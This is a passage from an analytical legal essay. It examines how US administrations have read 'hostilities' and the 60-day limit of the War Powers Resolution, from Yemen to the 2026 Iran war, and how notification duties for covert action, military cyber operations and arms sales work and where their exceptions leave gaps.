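Ma's *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities* traces the executive's current standard to Koh's testimony. Koh had stressed how unusual the circumstances in Libya were, but the executive soon argued elsewhere too that support for allies falls short of hostilities.

From 2015 a Saudi-led coalition fought the Houthi movement in Yemen. The United States refuelled Saudi planes in mid-air and provided intelligence, military advisers and arms. The Trump administration maintained that American troops were not involved in hostilities. This was easy to defend under the 1975 definition, because the refuelling crews were not exchanging fire with anyone. Ma objects that a supporting role does not by itself keep American forces out of hostilities. Both chambers of Congress agreed, and in 2019 they passed a resolution that counted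 refuelling as hostilities, which Trump vetoed. The executive's threshold was firing weapons, so in 2016 Obama reported American strikes on Houthi facilities but not the refuelling.

American forces were fighting the Houthis directly by October 2023. The destroyer *Carney* entered the Red Sea on 18 October, eleven days after Hamas attacked Israel. The next day it shot down missiles and drones, apparently aimed at Israel, over nine hours. On 31 December navy helicopters answering a merchant ship's distress call sank three Houthi boats and killed ten fighters. The International Crisis Group found no reports to Congress on any of these events.

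The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi targets in Yemen on 11 January 2024. President Biden reported four rounds of strikes in letters dated 12 and 24 January and 5 and 26 February. His administration called them "discrete strikes", and an unnamed official cited the Persian Gulf clashes of the 1980s as a precedent for treating the 60 days as interrupted. The 60 days would have ended on 12 March if counted continuously from the first letter. By 14 March the United States had carried out 44 strikes, and more followed until at least mid-July.

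Biden did not report many of these strikes, which commanders had ordered in what the administration called self-defence. For these, the administration appears to have relied on OLC's 1980 reading of "introduction". It told the Senate that the Resolution did not require reports when forces defended themselves during longstanding naval operations. It also counted strikes against imminent attacks as self-defence, so American forces could fire first without a report.

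The International Crisis Group objects that the Pentagon had sent the warships to the region after 7 October to deter a wider conflict, which looks very much like an active decision to put them in danger. It adds that some of the missiles they intercepted were aimed at Israel or at merchant ships, and that a commander who strikes first has plainly made a decision. OLC's 1980 example involved troops who came under fire where they were already stationed, and it does not cover attacking launch sites in Yemen. The administration never published its full reasoning. At a Senate hearing in February 2024, State Department witnesses could not state the legal basis for defending commercial ships.

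### The types of argument

Most of these arguments fall into five types. The self-defence argument makes a sixth, because it concerns the word "introduction".

| Type | What the lawyers argue | Examples before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | The fighting is too light or too intermittent | Somalia, Libya |
| Risk to one's own side | The enemy poses little threat to American forces | Libya |
| Splitting into episodes | Each clash ends, and the next starts a new 60 days | Persian Gulf, Islamic State in 2014, Houthis in 2024 |
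| Support short of combat | Allies are doing the fighting | Libya, Yemen |
| Implied approval | Congress has already consented through another law | Kosovo, Islamic State after the first strikes |
| Self-defence | Nobody "introduced" the forces into the fighting | Red Sea from 2023 |

Administrations can switch between legal arguments. In August and September 2014, Obama sent almost weekly reports on strikes against the Islamic State, as though each were a separate action. This approach became untenable as the campaign grew, and his lawyers turned to the authorisation Congress had passed in 2001.

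To claim implied approval, the president has to point to a statute, which Congress can repeal or amend. The other arguments depend instead on the executive's own account of the fighting, which members of Congress often cannot check.

The argument that an operation is not "hostilities" if it poses little risk to a country's own forces is likely to become more useful as weapons improve. Drones and long-range missiles protect the people who fire them without making strikes less deadly for the people they target. The Trump administration later relied on the low risk to Americans when it denied that its attacks on alleged drug boats were hostilities.

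## What happened to the 60-day limit in the boat strikes and the Iran war?

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. Trump reported the strike to Congress on 4 September, so the 60-day limit expired on 3 November. By 2 November, the United States had carried out 15 such strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific and killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

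The strikes continued after the deadline without a vote in Congress to authorise them. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, so the 60-day limit did not apply. An unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that even the broadest understanding of the Resolution covers only "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from ships did most of the killing, and the boats' crews were too far away to hit back.

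Trump's report of 4 September weakens this argument. Of the three triggers in section 4(a), only hostilities could have applied, because the boats were in international waters and the US had not enlarged its forces in any foreign country. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) points out that the same kind of strike therefore counted as hostilities in September but not in November. The White House could answer that it reported the first strike only as a courtesy. But if so, Congress can never tell from a report whether the 60 days have begun.

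The boat strikes clearly shared only one of the four limits in Koh's defence of the Libya operation, the low exposure of American forces. In 2025 the United States was not supporting an ally and had no Security Council resolution. The boat operation consisted entirely of strikes, whereas the Libya operation had also included refuelling and intelligence work. Koh had also thought a wider war unlikely, but in the autumn of 2025 the administration was preparing for possible action against Venezuela, which it attacked in January 2026.

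Two of the four limits were missing even if 15 strikes in two months is a low enough rate of fire to count as limited military means. Koh had said that his conclusion might change if any one of the limits were absent. Gaiser's reported advice treated a single factor as sufficient, which would exempt most drone and missile strikes.

The advice may also affect Congress's fast-track procedure for ordering forces out, which applies to "hostilities" too. Just Security warns that the executive could argue that a withdrawal resolution does not cover strikes of this kind. Meanwhile, the administration claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, because it wanted to use the wartime rules on killing while avoiding the 60-day limit. The campaign was continuing in May 2026.

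### The memo on seizing Maduro

In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. Soon after the raid, the administration released a redacted version of OLC's 23 December 2025 memo on the plan. It has not released the opinion on the boat strikes.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* examines the part of the memo that concerns authorisation rather than notification. OLC asked whether the operation would amount to "war in the constitutional sense", the same test it had applied to Libya. When OLC set out this test in 1994, for a deployment to Haiti, its lawyers first concluded that the deployment complied with the War Powers Resolution. In December 2025, they wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war, without deciding the constitutional question themselves.

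Their reasons are odd beside Gaiser's November advice that the boat strikes fell outside the Resolution because the risk to Americans was low. In December they expected "significant resistance" to the raid, with as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. Yet they thought that even losing the whole strike force would probably not make the raid a war, and they cited the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam for comparison. These are separate legal tests, one from a statute and one from the Constitution, but it is hard to think of an operation smaller than the Vietnam War that would both fall under the Resolution and count as a war.

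The lawyers found it hardest to say whether the raid might lead to a longer war. Officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or for unrest in Venezuela, and the lawyers treated the lack of a plan as a reason not to count the risk. Earlier OLC opinions had instead counted careful planning in an operation's favour. Treating the lack of a plan this way could also weaken notification, since officials who have avoided planning for what comes next have little to put in a report's estimate of scope and duration.

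### Iran from February to July 2026

The war with Iran was the largest American military action without Congress's authorisation since Korea, so the administration could not easily call it too small to count. Instead, it argued about when the war had ended. Most of the dates come from *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) and a Reuters report, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026).

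| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel begin attacking Iran |
| 2 March | Trump reports to Congress |
| 7 April | Trump orders a two-week ceasefire, which he later extends |
| 13 April | The US Navy begins to blockade Iranian ports |
| 19 April | A destroyer fires on the Iranian ship *Touska*, and marines seize it |
| 1 May | The 60 days end; Trump writes that hostilities have "terminated" |
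| 4 May | American forces protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz destroy six Iranian speedboats and shoot down drones and missiles |
| 17 June | Trump signs a memorandum of understanding with Iran |
| 7 July | The United States resumes its strikes |
| 10 July | Date of Trump's second report to Congress |
| 13 July | Trump says he is reinstating the blockade |

The day before the first deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", as CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reports. If the clock pauses, the days already used still count when fighting resumes, but if it stops for good, the president gets another 60 days. Trump took the second position in his letter of 1 May, writing that there had been "no exchange of fire" since 7 April and that the hostilities begun on 28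 February had "terminated".

The president could instead have claimed the 30-day extension, but he did not. He told reporters that day that the limit was unconstitutional. The letter did not make that argument, perhaps because OLC had written in 1993 that "in most circumstances" the time limit would not unconstitutionally restrict a president.

Several Republican senators had said that Congress would have to authorise the war if it lasted past 1 May. Everett (2026), in *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*, thought Trump had written the letter to sideline them, and that it confirmed a plan to restart the 60-day clock if the fighting resumed. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, read the letter differently. He said that if the conflict had ended, there should be no more hostilities, and that he expected the administration to work with Congress on an authorisation if they began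 again.

### Whether the hostilities had "terminated"

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed OLC, gives the best case for the letter before rejecting it in Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*. He writes that if the ceasefire had been a peace agreement followed by withdrawals, the limit would not have applied on 1 May under almost any definition of hostilities. Even a genuine ceasefire might have been enough, given how Reagan's lawyers treated the Persian Gulf clashes and Obama's treated Libya. There was much less fighting with Iran after 7 April than in Libya.

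That case has some force, because a president who has really stopped fighting should not have to bring every ship home on the 60th day, and Congress never said how far fighting must subside before hostilities are over. Biden had also treated his strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria as separate incidents, reporting them one by one from October 2023.

Goldsmith rejects the argument because section 4(a)(1) covers imminent involvement in hostilities as well as hostilities themselves. A pause in the shooting is therefore not enough if American forces are still in a situation where fighting is clearly likely. They were still in that situation after 7 April. The navy was blockading Iran and had turned back 45 commercial ships by early May. Iran was still using force in the region, and the American presence there had grown. Days after the ceasefire, Hegseth said that the military could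 return to action "at the push of a button". AP (2026) reports that Trump, in his letter of 1 May, described the Iranian threat to American forces as still "significant".

Anderson reaches the same result from the executive's own 1975 definition. A serious risk from hostile fire is enough to meet that definition, and a blockade works only because the navy is ready to shoot at ships that refuse to stop.

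The wording of section 5(b) is another problem for the administration. The section orders the president to "terminate any use" of the armed forces that required the report, so the use has to end whether or not the forces are shooting on the 60th day. Trump had reported military action against Iran in March, and the navy was still acting against it on 1 May. The administration's best answer is that the blockade was a different use of force from the bombing. If so, and if a blockade involves at least imminent hostilities, it needed its own report by 15 April, and its own 60 days would have ended on 14 June. Anderson found no public report on the blockade, the seizure of the *Touska* or the escort operation by 8 May. So the administration claimed the benefit of a separate episode without filing the report that would have started a separate deadline, whereas Reagan and Biden had sent such reports.

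The administration might argue that a blockade is not hostilities, but Just Security replies that OLC has called a blockade "a belligerent act" and that the Supreme Court treated Lincoln's blockade of the South as conclusive evidence of war. For this reason, Kennedy's officials called their blockade during the Cuban missile crisis a "quarantine". These authorities do not interpret the 1973 statute, and a lawyer could argue, as Koh did, that "hostilities" has its own meaning there. But Congress chose the word for its breadth, so it would be strange if it excluded an act of war.

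Just Security also argues that the letter was wrong even on the narrow definition, because American forces had fired since the ceasefire. This is the weaker half of its case. The *Touska* was a merchant ship, and only the Americans are known to have fired, so a lawyer could deny there was an "exchange". The fighting of 4 May came three days after the letter. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 5 May that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times. Just Security takes him to mean since the ceasefire, but Anderson places the attacks in the first two days of the escort operation. If Anderson is right, the attacks do not contradict what Trump wrote on 1 May, though they show he was wrong to treat the danger as past.

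Officials described the May fighting in ways that would help them later. Hegseth called the escort operation temporary and "separate and distinct" from the bombing campaign. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called it defensive and said there would be no shooting unless Iran shot first. Caine said the Iranian attacks were "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", a threshold that does not appear in the Resolution.

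Goldsmith finds it hard to say whether this stretched the law further than some earlier presidents had. "Not crazy" seems fair as a comparison with Libya or the Persian Gulf, but it is too generous given the statute's wording, because section 5(b) lists what lifts or extends the deadline and does not include a ceasefire. On 7 June a group of senators wrote to Trump that his reasoning conflicted with the statute and with OLC's past interpretations, and asked him to release the OLC opinion behind it (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

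### Whether the July strikes started a new 60 days

The ceasefire broke down in July. Trump said that Iran had violated the June memorandum by attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and he ordered new strikes on 7 July. *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran* (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, 2026) dates his letter notifying Congress to 10 July, which would make it a day late under the 48-hour deadline. According to Zengerle, the administration saw the letter as starting a new 60-day period.

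The administration's case was better than in May. According to Berkemeyer's *Trump Restarts War Powers Clock With New Iran Campaign*, its position was that Iran's violation had created a new conflict. Three months had passed since the ceasefire, the two governments had signed a memorandum, and the new strikes had a new cause. This time Trump also sent a report. Some gap in the fighting must be long enough to restart the clock. If the United States fought Iran in 2026 and again in 2036, nobody would count the days of the first war against the 60 allowed in the second. The Resolution does not specify how long the gap has to be.

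Section 4(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution offers a test, though not one measured in days. It requires a new report when forces "are introduced" into actual or imminent hostilities, which implies that they had been out of them. If the forces had stayed in danger of imminent fighting since February, the July strikes continued the use of force that Trump reported in March, and the 60-day deadline for that use of force had long passed. Given the blockade and the clashes in May, the better reading is that the forces stayed in such danger for at least the first part of the ceasefire.

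The weeks after 17 June are harder to judge. The two sides had an agreement, and Trump had presumably lifted the blockade, since he spoke in July of "reinstating" it. If the hostilities ended at all, they more plausibly ended in June than on 7 April. An ending in June might have justified a new 60 days from July, but it would have come too late to support the letter of 1 May or to make the use of force between 1 May and 17 June lawful.

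Restarting the 60-day count after a ceasefire is open to abuse because the president largely controls the pauses. Trump wrote on 1 May that he had "ordered" the ceasefire. If a ceasefire erases the days already used, a president can avoid the limit by ordering one and resuming fighting when he chooses. Iran's conduct also mattered in this case, since it attacked the ships, and a president should be able to respond to that. But section 5(b) would not have stopped Trump from asking Congress for authorisation at any time since February.

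Talk of a "new 60 days" also wrongly implies that the Resolution authorises the president to fight for that long. A conservative critic quoted in Wilkins's *‘Not How It Works’* (2026) rightly objected that it gives the president no "free" 60 days. The Resolution limits how long operations can last without authorisation from Congress, and a president who stays within that limit still needs some other legal basis for fighting. Senators from both parties pressed the administration on the restart later that month, as IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) describes.

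### The deadline under each theory

The 60-day clock for Trump's first report ran for 36 days, from 2 March to the ceasefire of 7 April. If the ceasefire only paused the clock, 24 days were left when the strikes resumed on 7 July. If the clock restarted, a new 60 days began on 9 July, when the second report was due.

| Treatment of the ceasefire | Deadline | With the full 30-day extension |
|---|---|---|
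| It made no difference | 1 May | 31 May |
| It paused the clock from 7 April to 7 July | 31 July | 30 August |
| It ended the first 60 days, and a new period began in July | 7 September | 7 October |

The second row uses a reading favourable to Hegseth's idea of a pause, in which nothing between April and July counted as hostilities. If the blockade counted, the 60-day clock resumed on 13 April and ran out on 7 May.

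Under the theory that each pause resets the clock, a president can keep resuming a war indefinitely without asking Congress. He can fight for 62 days at a time, the 60-day limit plus the two days he has for reporting. With one-day pauses, he can fight on 360 days of a year. With pauses as long as the 91 days between the April ceasefire and the July strikes, he can still fight about two-fifths of the time. In general, with pauses of *p* days, he can fight for 62 ÷ (62 + *p*) of the time. Only a minimum length for the pause, or a cap on total days of fighting against the same enemy, would limit the total, and the executive's lawyers have proposed neither.

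In practice no government would schedule a war this way, and an enemy might keep fighting during the pause. But the reset theory cannot be the right reading of section 5(b), because a deadline that a one-day pause can cancel would not have been worth overriding a veto to enact. A more careful version, in which only a real end to the danger resets the clock, avoids this problem, but it relies on the executive to judge honestly whether the danger has ended.

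### After the second deadline

Even on the administration's own theory, the new period ended on 7 September. The war was still going on in mid-September, when the House voted again for withdrawal. Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul*, a Romanian news report on the vote, mentions no new legal argument from the administration. It cites the Pentagon's statement that Operation Epic Fury, the name for the original attacks, had ended in May. That statement might help to defend the restart, but neither it nor the administration's other public arguments from May and July covered fighting after 7 September. The White House may have given Congress other arguments privately.

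If Congress passed extra funding for the war, OLC could argue, as it had for Kosovo, that the funding implied approval. Republicans were seeking up to $73 billion, in a package that had stalled in the Senate. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war had cost about $38 billion by 1 August, which makes it hard to describe as a few isolated clashes.

In November American forces struck Qeshm Island, in Iran. The administration called these strikes defensive, according to *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026). Kuwait and Bahrain reported intercepting Iranian attacks on 18 November. On 24 November, 269 days after the war began, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) still described the administration as pursuing it.

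The word "defensive" may have been meant for the public rather than as a legal argument, but it fits the claim, also made about the Red Sea, that forces defending themselves have not been "introduced" into hostilities. Congress partly addressed that claim in 2023, when it required the president to report any unauthorised attack or hostilities involving American forces, "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity". Trump therefore had to tell Congress about Qeshm even if the action was defensive. But a report under the 2023 rule does not start the 60 days, because section 5(b) refers only to reports under section 4(a)(1).

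## How do notification duties for covert action, cyber operations and arms sales work, and where do they fail?

Congress has drafted other notification duties more tightly than the War Powers Resolution. Some require notice before the government acts, and others describe the operations they cover in more detail than the word "hostilities" does. Most of their weaknesses are in their exceptions.

| Activity | Trigger | When notice is due | Who receives it | Main exceptions |
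|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president approves a finding | Before the action begins | The intelligence committees | Delayed notice; "traditional military activities" |
| Military cyber operation | The operation counts as "sensitive" | Within 48 hours afterwards | The defence committees | Low risk ratings; covert action |
| Sensitive military operation | A targeted killing or capture, self-defence or a rescue | Within 48 hours afterwards | The defence committees | Operations outside the military's own legal authority |
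| Large arms sale | The price reaches a set amount | 15 or 30 days before the final steps | The Speaker and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Emergency certification |

### Findings and covert action

Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to hide its role. The president may authorise it only if he determines that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. He must set out that determination in a document called a finding, which some lawyers have proposed as a model for military AI.

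A finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and state whether the president expects to use outsiders not bound by American rules. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the president's decision when he makes it and write the finding from that record within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. The next section of the Code bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. Officials who want the operation therefore need him to issue one, whereas the War Powers Resolution does not cut off a commander's funds if the president fails to report.

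The president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. If he decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, he can tell only the "Gang of Eight": the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees and the four party leaders in Congress. He must give them his reasons in writing and send the other committee members a general description. After 180 days he must show those members the finding or give his reasons again, and he can keep giving reasons indefinitely.

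The president can also act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand. He must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The statute does not say how many days "timely" allows. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) attaches the "timely fashion" requirement to Gang of Eight notices, but the statute applies it when the president has given no prior notice at all.

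### The finding on arms for Iran

The 1980 version of the law contained the same phrase. On 17 January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding authorising secret missile transfers to Iran. His administration wanted better relations with Iran and the release of Americans held hostage in Lebanon. It told Congress nothing for about ten months, until a Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings in November.

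During those months, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), CIA director William Casey agreed to tell the Senate intelligence committee in advance when an ongoing covert operation would supply "significant military equipment" for the first time. He reportedly agreed to this several months after Reagan had signed the unreported finding.

The Justice Department's OLC defended the delay in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (17 December 1986). It argued that the Constitution gives the president almost complete authority over foreign relations, so any statute touching that authority must leave him as much discretion as its wording allows. It called the word "timely" "inherently vague" and read the statute to require notice as soon as the president judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's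 success. It objected that a fixed number of days would obstruct any operation that took longer.

OLC also argued from the text that Congress may have wanted "timely fashion" to be a looser standard. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress had required agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". A Senate report explained that phrase as notice without delay but gave no such explanation of "timely fashion". A looser standard would still set a deadline, though. The opinion quotes Senator Huddleston, the bill's sponsor, who told the Senate in 1980 that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but "would not be able to claim the identical authority to withhold timely notice". OLC relied on the first part of his answer and made little use of the second.

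On OLC's reading, the president has to notify Congress only when he decides that secrecy no longer matters, so he could keep a delicate operation from Congress for years. OLC added that he could treat several related operations as one and wait until all of them had ended. The same administration later did the reverse in the Persian Gulf, where it put off the 60-day deadline by treating its clashes with Iran as separate events.

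The lawyers were less confident than their conclusion of "virtually unfettered discretion" suggests. They conceded in a footnote that the vague wording left room for dispute about the strength of the president's position. They explained that they had written under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to cover the arguments on both sides.

### What Congress changed in 1991

Congress rewrote the covert action law in 1991 and closed several gaps. White House lawyers had argued, in a paper held by the Reagan Library, that no statute required a presidential finding to be in writing. The new law required written findings, banned retroactive ones and made presidents disclose the use of third parties.

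The final bill kept the phrase "in a timely fashion". President George H. W. Bush had refused to sign an earlier version, partly because, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he objected to how the accompanying report explained that phrase. He had told the House committee's chairman that he intended to give any delayed notice "within a few days". The House and Senate negotiators endorsed this approach but admitted that a statute could not stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer.

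That history makes a delay of ten months harder to defend today. However, the statute still sets no deadline for notice, and one president's stated intention does not bind his successors. When Congress amended the law in 2010, it added the 180-day rule and the general description for other committee members, but again did not define "timely".

### Traditional military activities

The law also excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities", and routine support for them, from the definition of covert action. The statute does not define these activities, but the Congressional Research Service quotes a 1991 explanation by the two chambers' negotiators that sets conditions for the military ones. An American military commander must direct and control the activity, and it must precede and relate to hostilities that are under way or anticipated. The government's role in the overall operation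 must also be apparent or one that it will acknowledge. This last condition applies to the operation as a whole, so a particular mission within it can stay secret.

Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, because armies scout and deceive before most battles and a president could not sensibly write a finding for each reconnaissance patrol. The word "anticipated" is the problem, since a planner can connect almost any secret mission to a war that might happen one day. The Pentagon calls such work "operational preparation of the environment", a term from military doctrine that covers close reconnaissance of a target and building infrastructure in a possible battle area. According to a 2009 House report, the department used the label even with "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation", so these activities often escaped the intelligence committees' scrutiny.

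The Senate committee wrote that support stops being routine, and needs a finding, when it involves secretly recruiting or training foreigners or swaying public opinion in the target country. But Congress did not put this limit on the exclusion into the statute's text either.

Suppose the United States wants to secretly disable a radar station in another country. If the CIA does it, the president signs a finding and the intelligence committees are told beforehand, unless he uses an exception. If special forces do it under a commander preparing for a war that the United States expects to acknowledge, no finding is needed. The defence committees (Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber) oversee the operation instead, and they usually hear about sensitive operations afterwards.

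Moving an operation to another agency does not by itself exempt it from the covert action rules, since any department can carry out a covert action. But moving it to the military makes the exclusion available, and executive officials decide whether it applies. Both chambers reserve seats on their intelligence committees for members of the defence committees, so a few legislators may hear what officials tell each committee.

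### Secret operations in cyberspace

Officials disagreed for years about whether a secret cyber operation far from any battlefield needed a finding. In 2018 Congress settled the question in the military's favour. The negotiators on that year's defence bill complained that the Pentagon could in effect propose only operations it could conduct openly. They saw no logical reason to allow secret military activity on land, at sea and in the air but not in cyberspace.

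The result is section 394(c) of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*), under which a clandestine military cyber operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity". The section defines a clandestine operation partly by the intent that it will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", almost the same words that section 3093 uses for covert action. So a military cyber operation does not count as covert action even if it is carried out with the intent that would make a CIA operation covert.

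The operation still needs a military purpose, but the permitted purposes include deterring attacks on the United States and supporting "information related capabilities". Section 394 also omits the 1991 condition that the government's role in the wider operation be open or be acknowledged later. That weakens the comparison between cyber operations and operations on land, at sea and in the air, where the 1991 negotiators expected the condition to apply.

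Congress does receive quarterly briefings on military cyber operations. In December 2017 it had also created a faster notice for the riskier ones, now section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The secretary of defense has 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation" to notify the defence committees in writing. Two conditions make an operation sensitive:

- It is meant to affect a foreign terrorist organisation or country with which American forces are not in hostilities, or are in hostilities that the government has not publicly acknowledged.
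- It has a medium or high rating for collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or it results in medium or high collateral effects. The secretary can also choose to include other operations.

The weakness of this definition is that it relies on the military's own ratings, so an operation that planners rate low on every count may not require notice within 48 hours. The definition also counts actual collateral effects, which means a low forecast alone does not remove the duty to notify. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours of the use of any approved cyber capability as a weapon, whatever its rating. Neither duty applies to covert actions, which have their own rules.

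Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 leaves oversight unchanged for some cyber operations, particularly those that prepare for a conventional attack. The committees must protect the classified information in the notices, so outsiders cannot count the notices as Bridgeman counted War Powers reports.

Section 395 borrows the term "hostilities" from section 4 of the War Powers Resolution, but a narrow reading has the opposite effect here. It brings more operations under the duty to notify, because the duty applies where there are no hostilities. While Trump acknowledged hostilities with Iran in the spring of 2026, a cyber operation against Iran did not meet the first condition of section 395's definition. When he wrote on 1 May that the hostilities had "terminated", his statement implied that any risky cyber operation against Iran again required notice within 48 hours. An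 administration that relies on one meaning of "hostilities" should have to accept it under both laws.

### The 48-hour rule for sensitive military operations

Section 130f, also in title 10 of the U.S. Code, has the same 48-hour deadline and recipients, but it does not depend on ratings. It applies when the armed forces carry out a lethal or capture operation against a specific person, alone or with a foreign partner. It also covers operations in self-defence or in defence of partners, and operations that free someone from hostile foreign forces.

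Congress reached this wording in stages. The 2013 version covered only killings and captures outside "a theater of major hostilities" and required "prompt" notice. In 2016 Congress set the 48-hour deadline and extended the duty to operations in self-defence, but only outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict". In 2018 it replaced that phrase with an exemption for Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, and in 2021 it removed the exemption. Officials no longer have to decide how to classify a conflict to know whether the duty applies.

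The section's current text covers actions that executive lawyers have treated as outside the War Powers Resolution. Its wording includes self-defence strikes like those in the Red Sea in 2024, as well as the capture of Maduro. But the notice goes only to the defence committees, can arrive after the operation is over, and does not start a deadline for ending the operation. The section also covers only operations "conducted under this title", so a CIA drone strike would come under the covert action rules.

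### Arms sales and the emergency waiver

The duty to notify is hardest to dispute for arms sales because it depends mainly on price. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the Arms Export Control Act requires formal notice 30 calendar days before the final steps of a government-to-government sale. The duty applies to major defence equipment worth at least $14 million and to other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million. For NATO members and a few other allies, including Israel, the notice period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher.

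The committees usually get an informal preview before the formal notice, a practice that dates from 1976. Their leaders can then place a "hold" on the sale. Holds have no legal force, but administrations have often respected them. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced a hold in September 2026 on $2.8 billion of heavy weaponry for Israel, as reported in ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026). The Trump administration had already overridden holds in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*.

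A formal objection is harder because, since the *Chadha* decision, Congress has had to pass a law to stop a sale, and the president can veto it. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) treats this requirement as an erosion of the "core bargain" in arms export law. Congress has never blocked a sale through a joint resolution of disapproval.

The president can also waive the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interest of national security. He must give a detailed justification, but the Act does not define an emergency. Congress still learns of the sale but has no time to object before it goes ahead.

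In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the waiver for about $8 billion in sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, citing "Iranian aggression". The Senate passed three resolutions against the Saudi and Emirati sales. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes, as Legis1 recounts.

The State Department's inspector general reported in August 2020 that Pompeo had followed the Act's requirements, but did not assess whether an emergency had existed. The office found that the department had not fully assessed the risk that the precision-guided weapons would kill civilians. It also counted 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2017 that fell below the notification amounts, worth about $11.2 billion in total. Most of them may have been ordinary small orders, but they show how much can be transferred without notification when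 the duty to notify depends on the price of each sale.

The waiver has since become more common. The Biden administration used it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*, and for Israel in late 2023. After a second waiver for Israel that December, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still called such decisions "rare, but not unprecedented". Secretary of State Marco Rubio then used emergency powers at least four times in 2025 and 2026. The figures below come from Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* (2025), Responsible Statecraft and Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026).

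| Date | Buyers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Israel | About $4 billion |
| 6 March 2026 | Israel | Nearly $660 million |
| 20 March 2026 | United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Jordan | At least $16.5 billion |
| 1 May 2026 | Qatar, Kuwait, Israel, United Arab Emirates | Over $8.6 billion |

Estimates for 20 March differ. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* gives more than $23 billion in 11 packages, some of which the administration had never formally submitted to Congress. Common Dreams' *US Argues 'Emergency' of Iran War Means Israel Needs 20,000+ More Bombs* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, describes the waiver of 6 March 2026 as the first formal emergency of Trump's second term for arms to Israel, which appears to conflict with the declaration Rubio signed a year earlier.

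There was a real case for urgency in March 2026, because Iran was attacking the Gulf states buying the weapons. The case was strongest for weapons already in stock, such as some of the bombs for Israel. But Meeks objected that only one of the sales in a package of over $25 billion included weapons ready for immediate export (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin for Abusing Emergency Authorities to Bypass Congress*). Most of the State Department's announcements also indicated that contractors still had to make the arms. An earlier contract can bring delivery forward by a few weeks, which may matter in a long war, but that hardly explains why the committees had no preview of several of the largest sales.

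Meeks also called the March waiver for Israel "an emergency of the Trump administration's own creation". The Act does not exclude emergencies that a president helped to cause, so a president who starts a war without Congress can then use that war to skip congressional review of arms sales.

Rubio issued the waiver on 1 May, the same day Trump told Congress that hostilities with Iran had "terminated". A certification to Congress, printed in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), referred to "the immediacy of the challenge at hand". Both positions can be true, since allies may face a threat while American forces are no longer fighting. But American forces were in the same region facing the same enemy, so an emergency there counts against the claim that they no longer faced imminent hostilities.

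### Which exceptions do the most work

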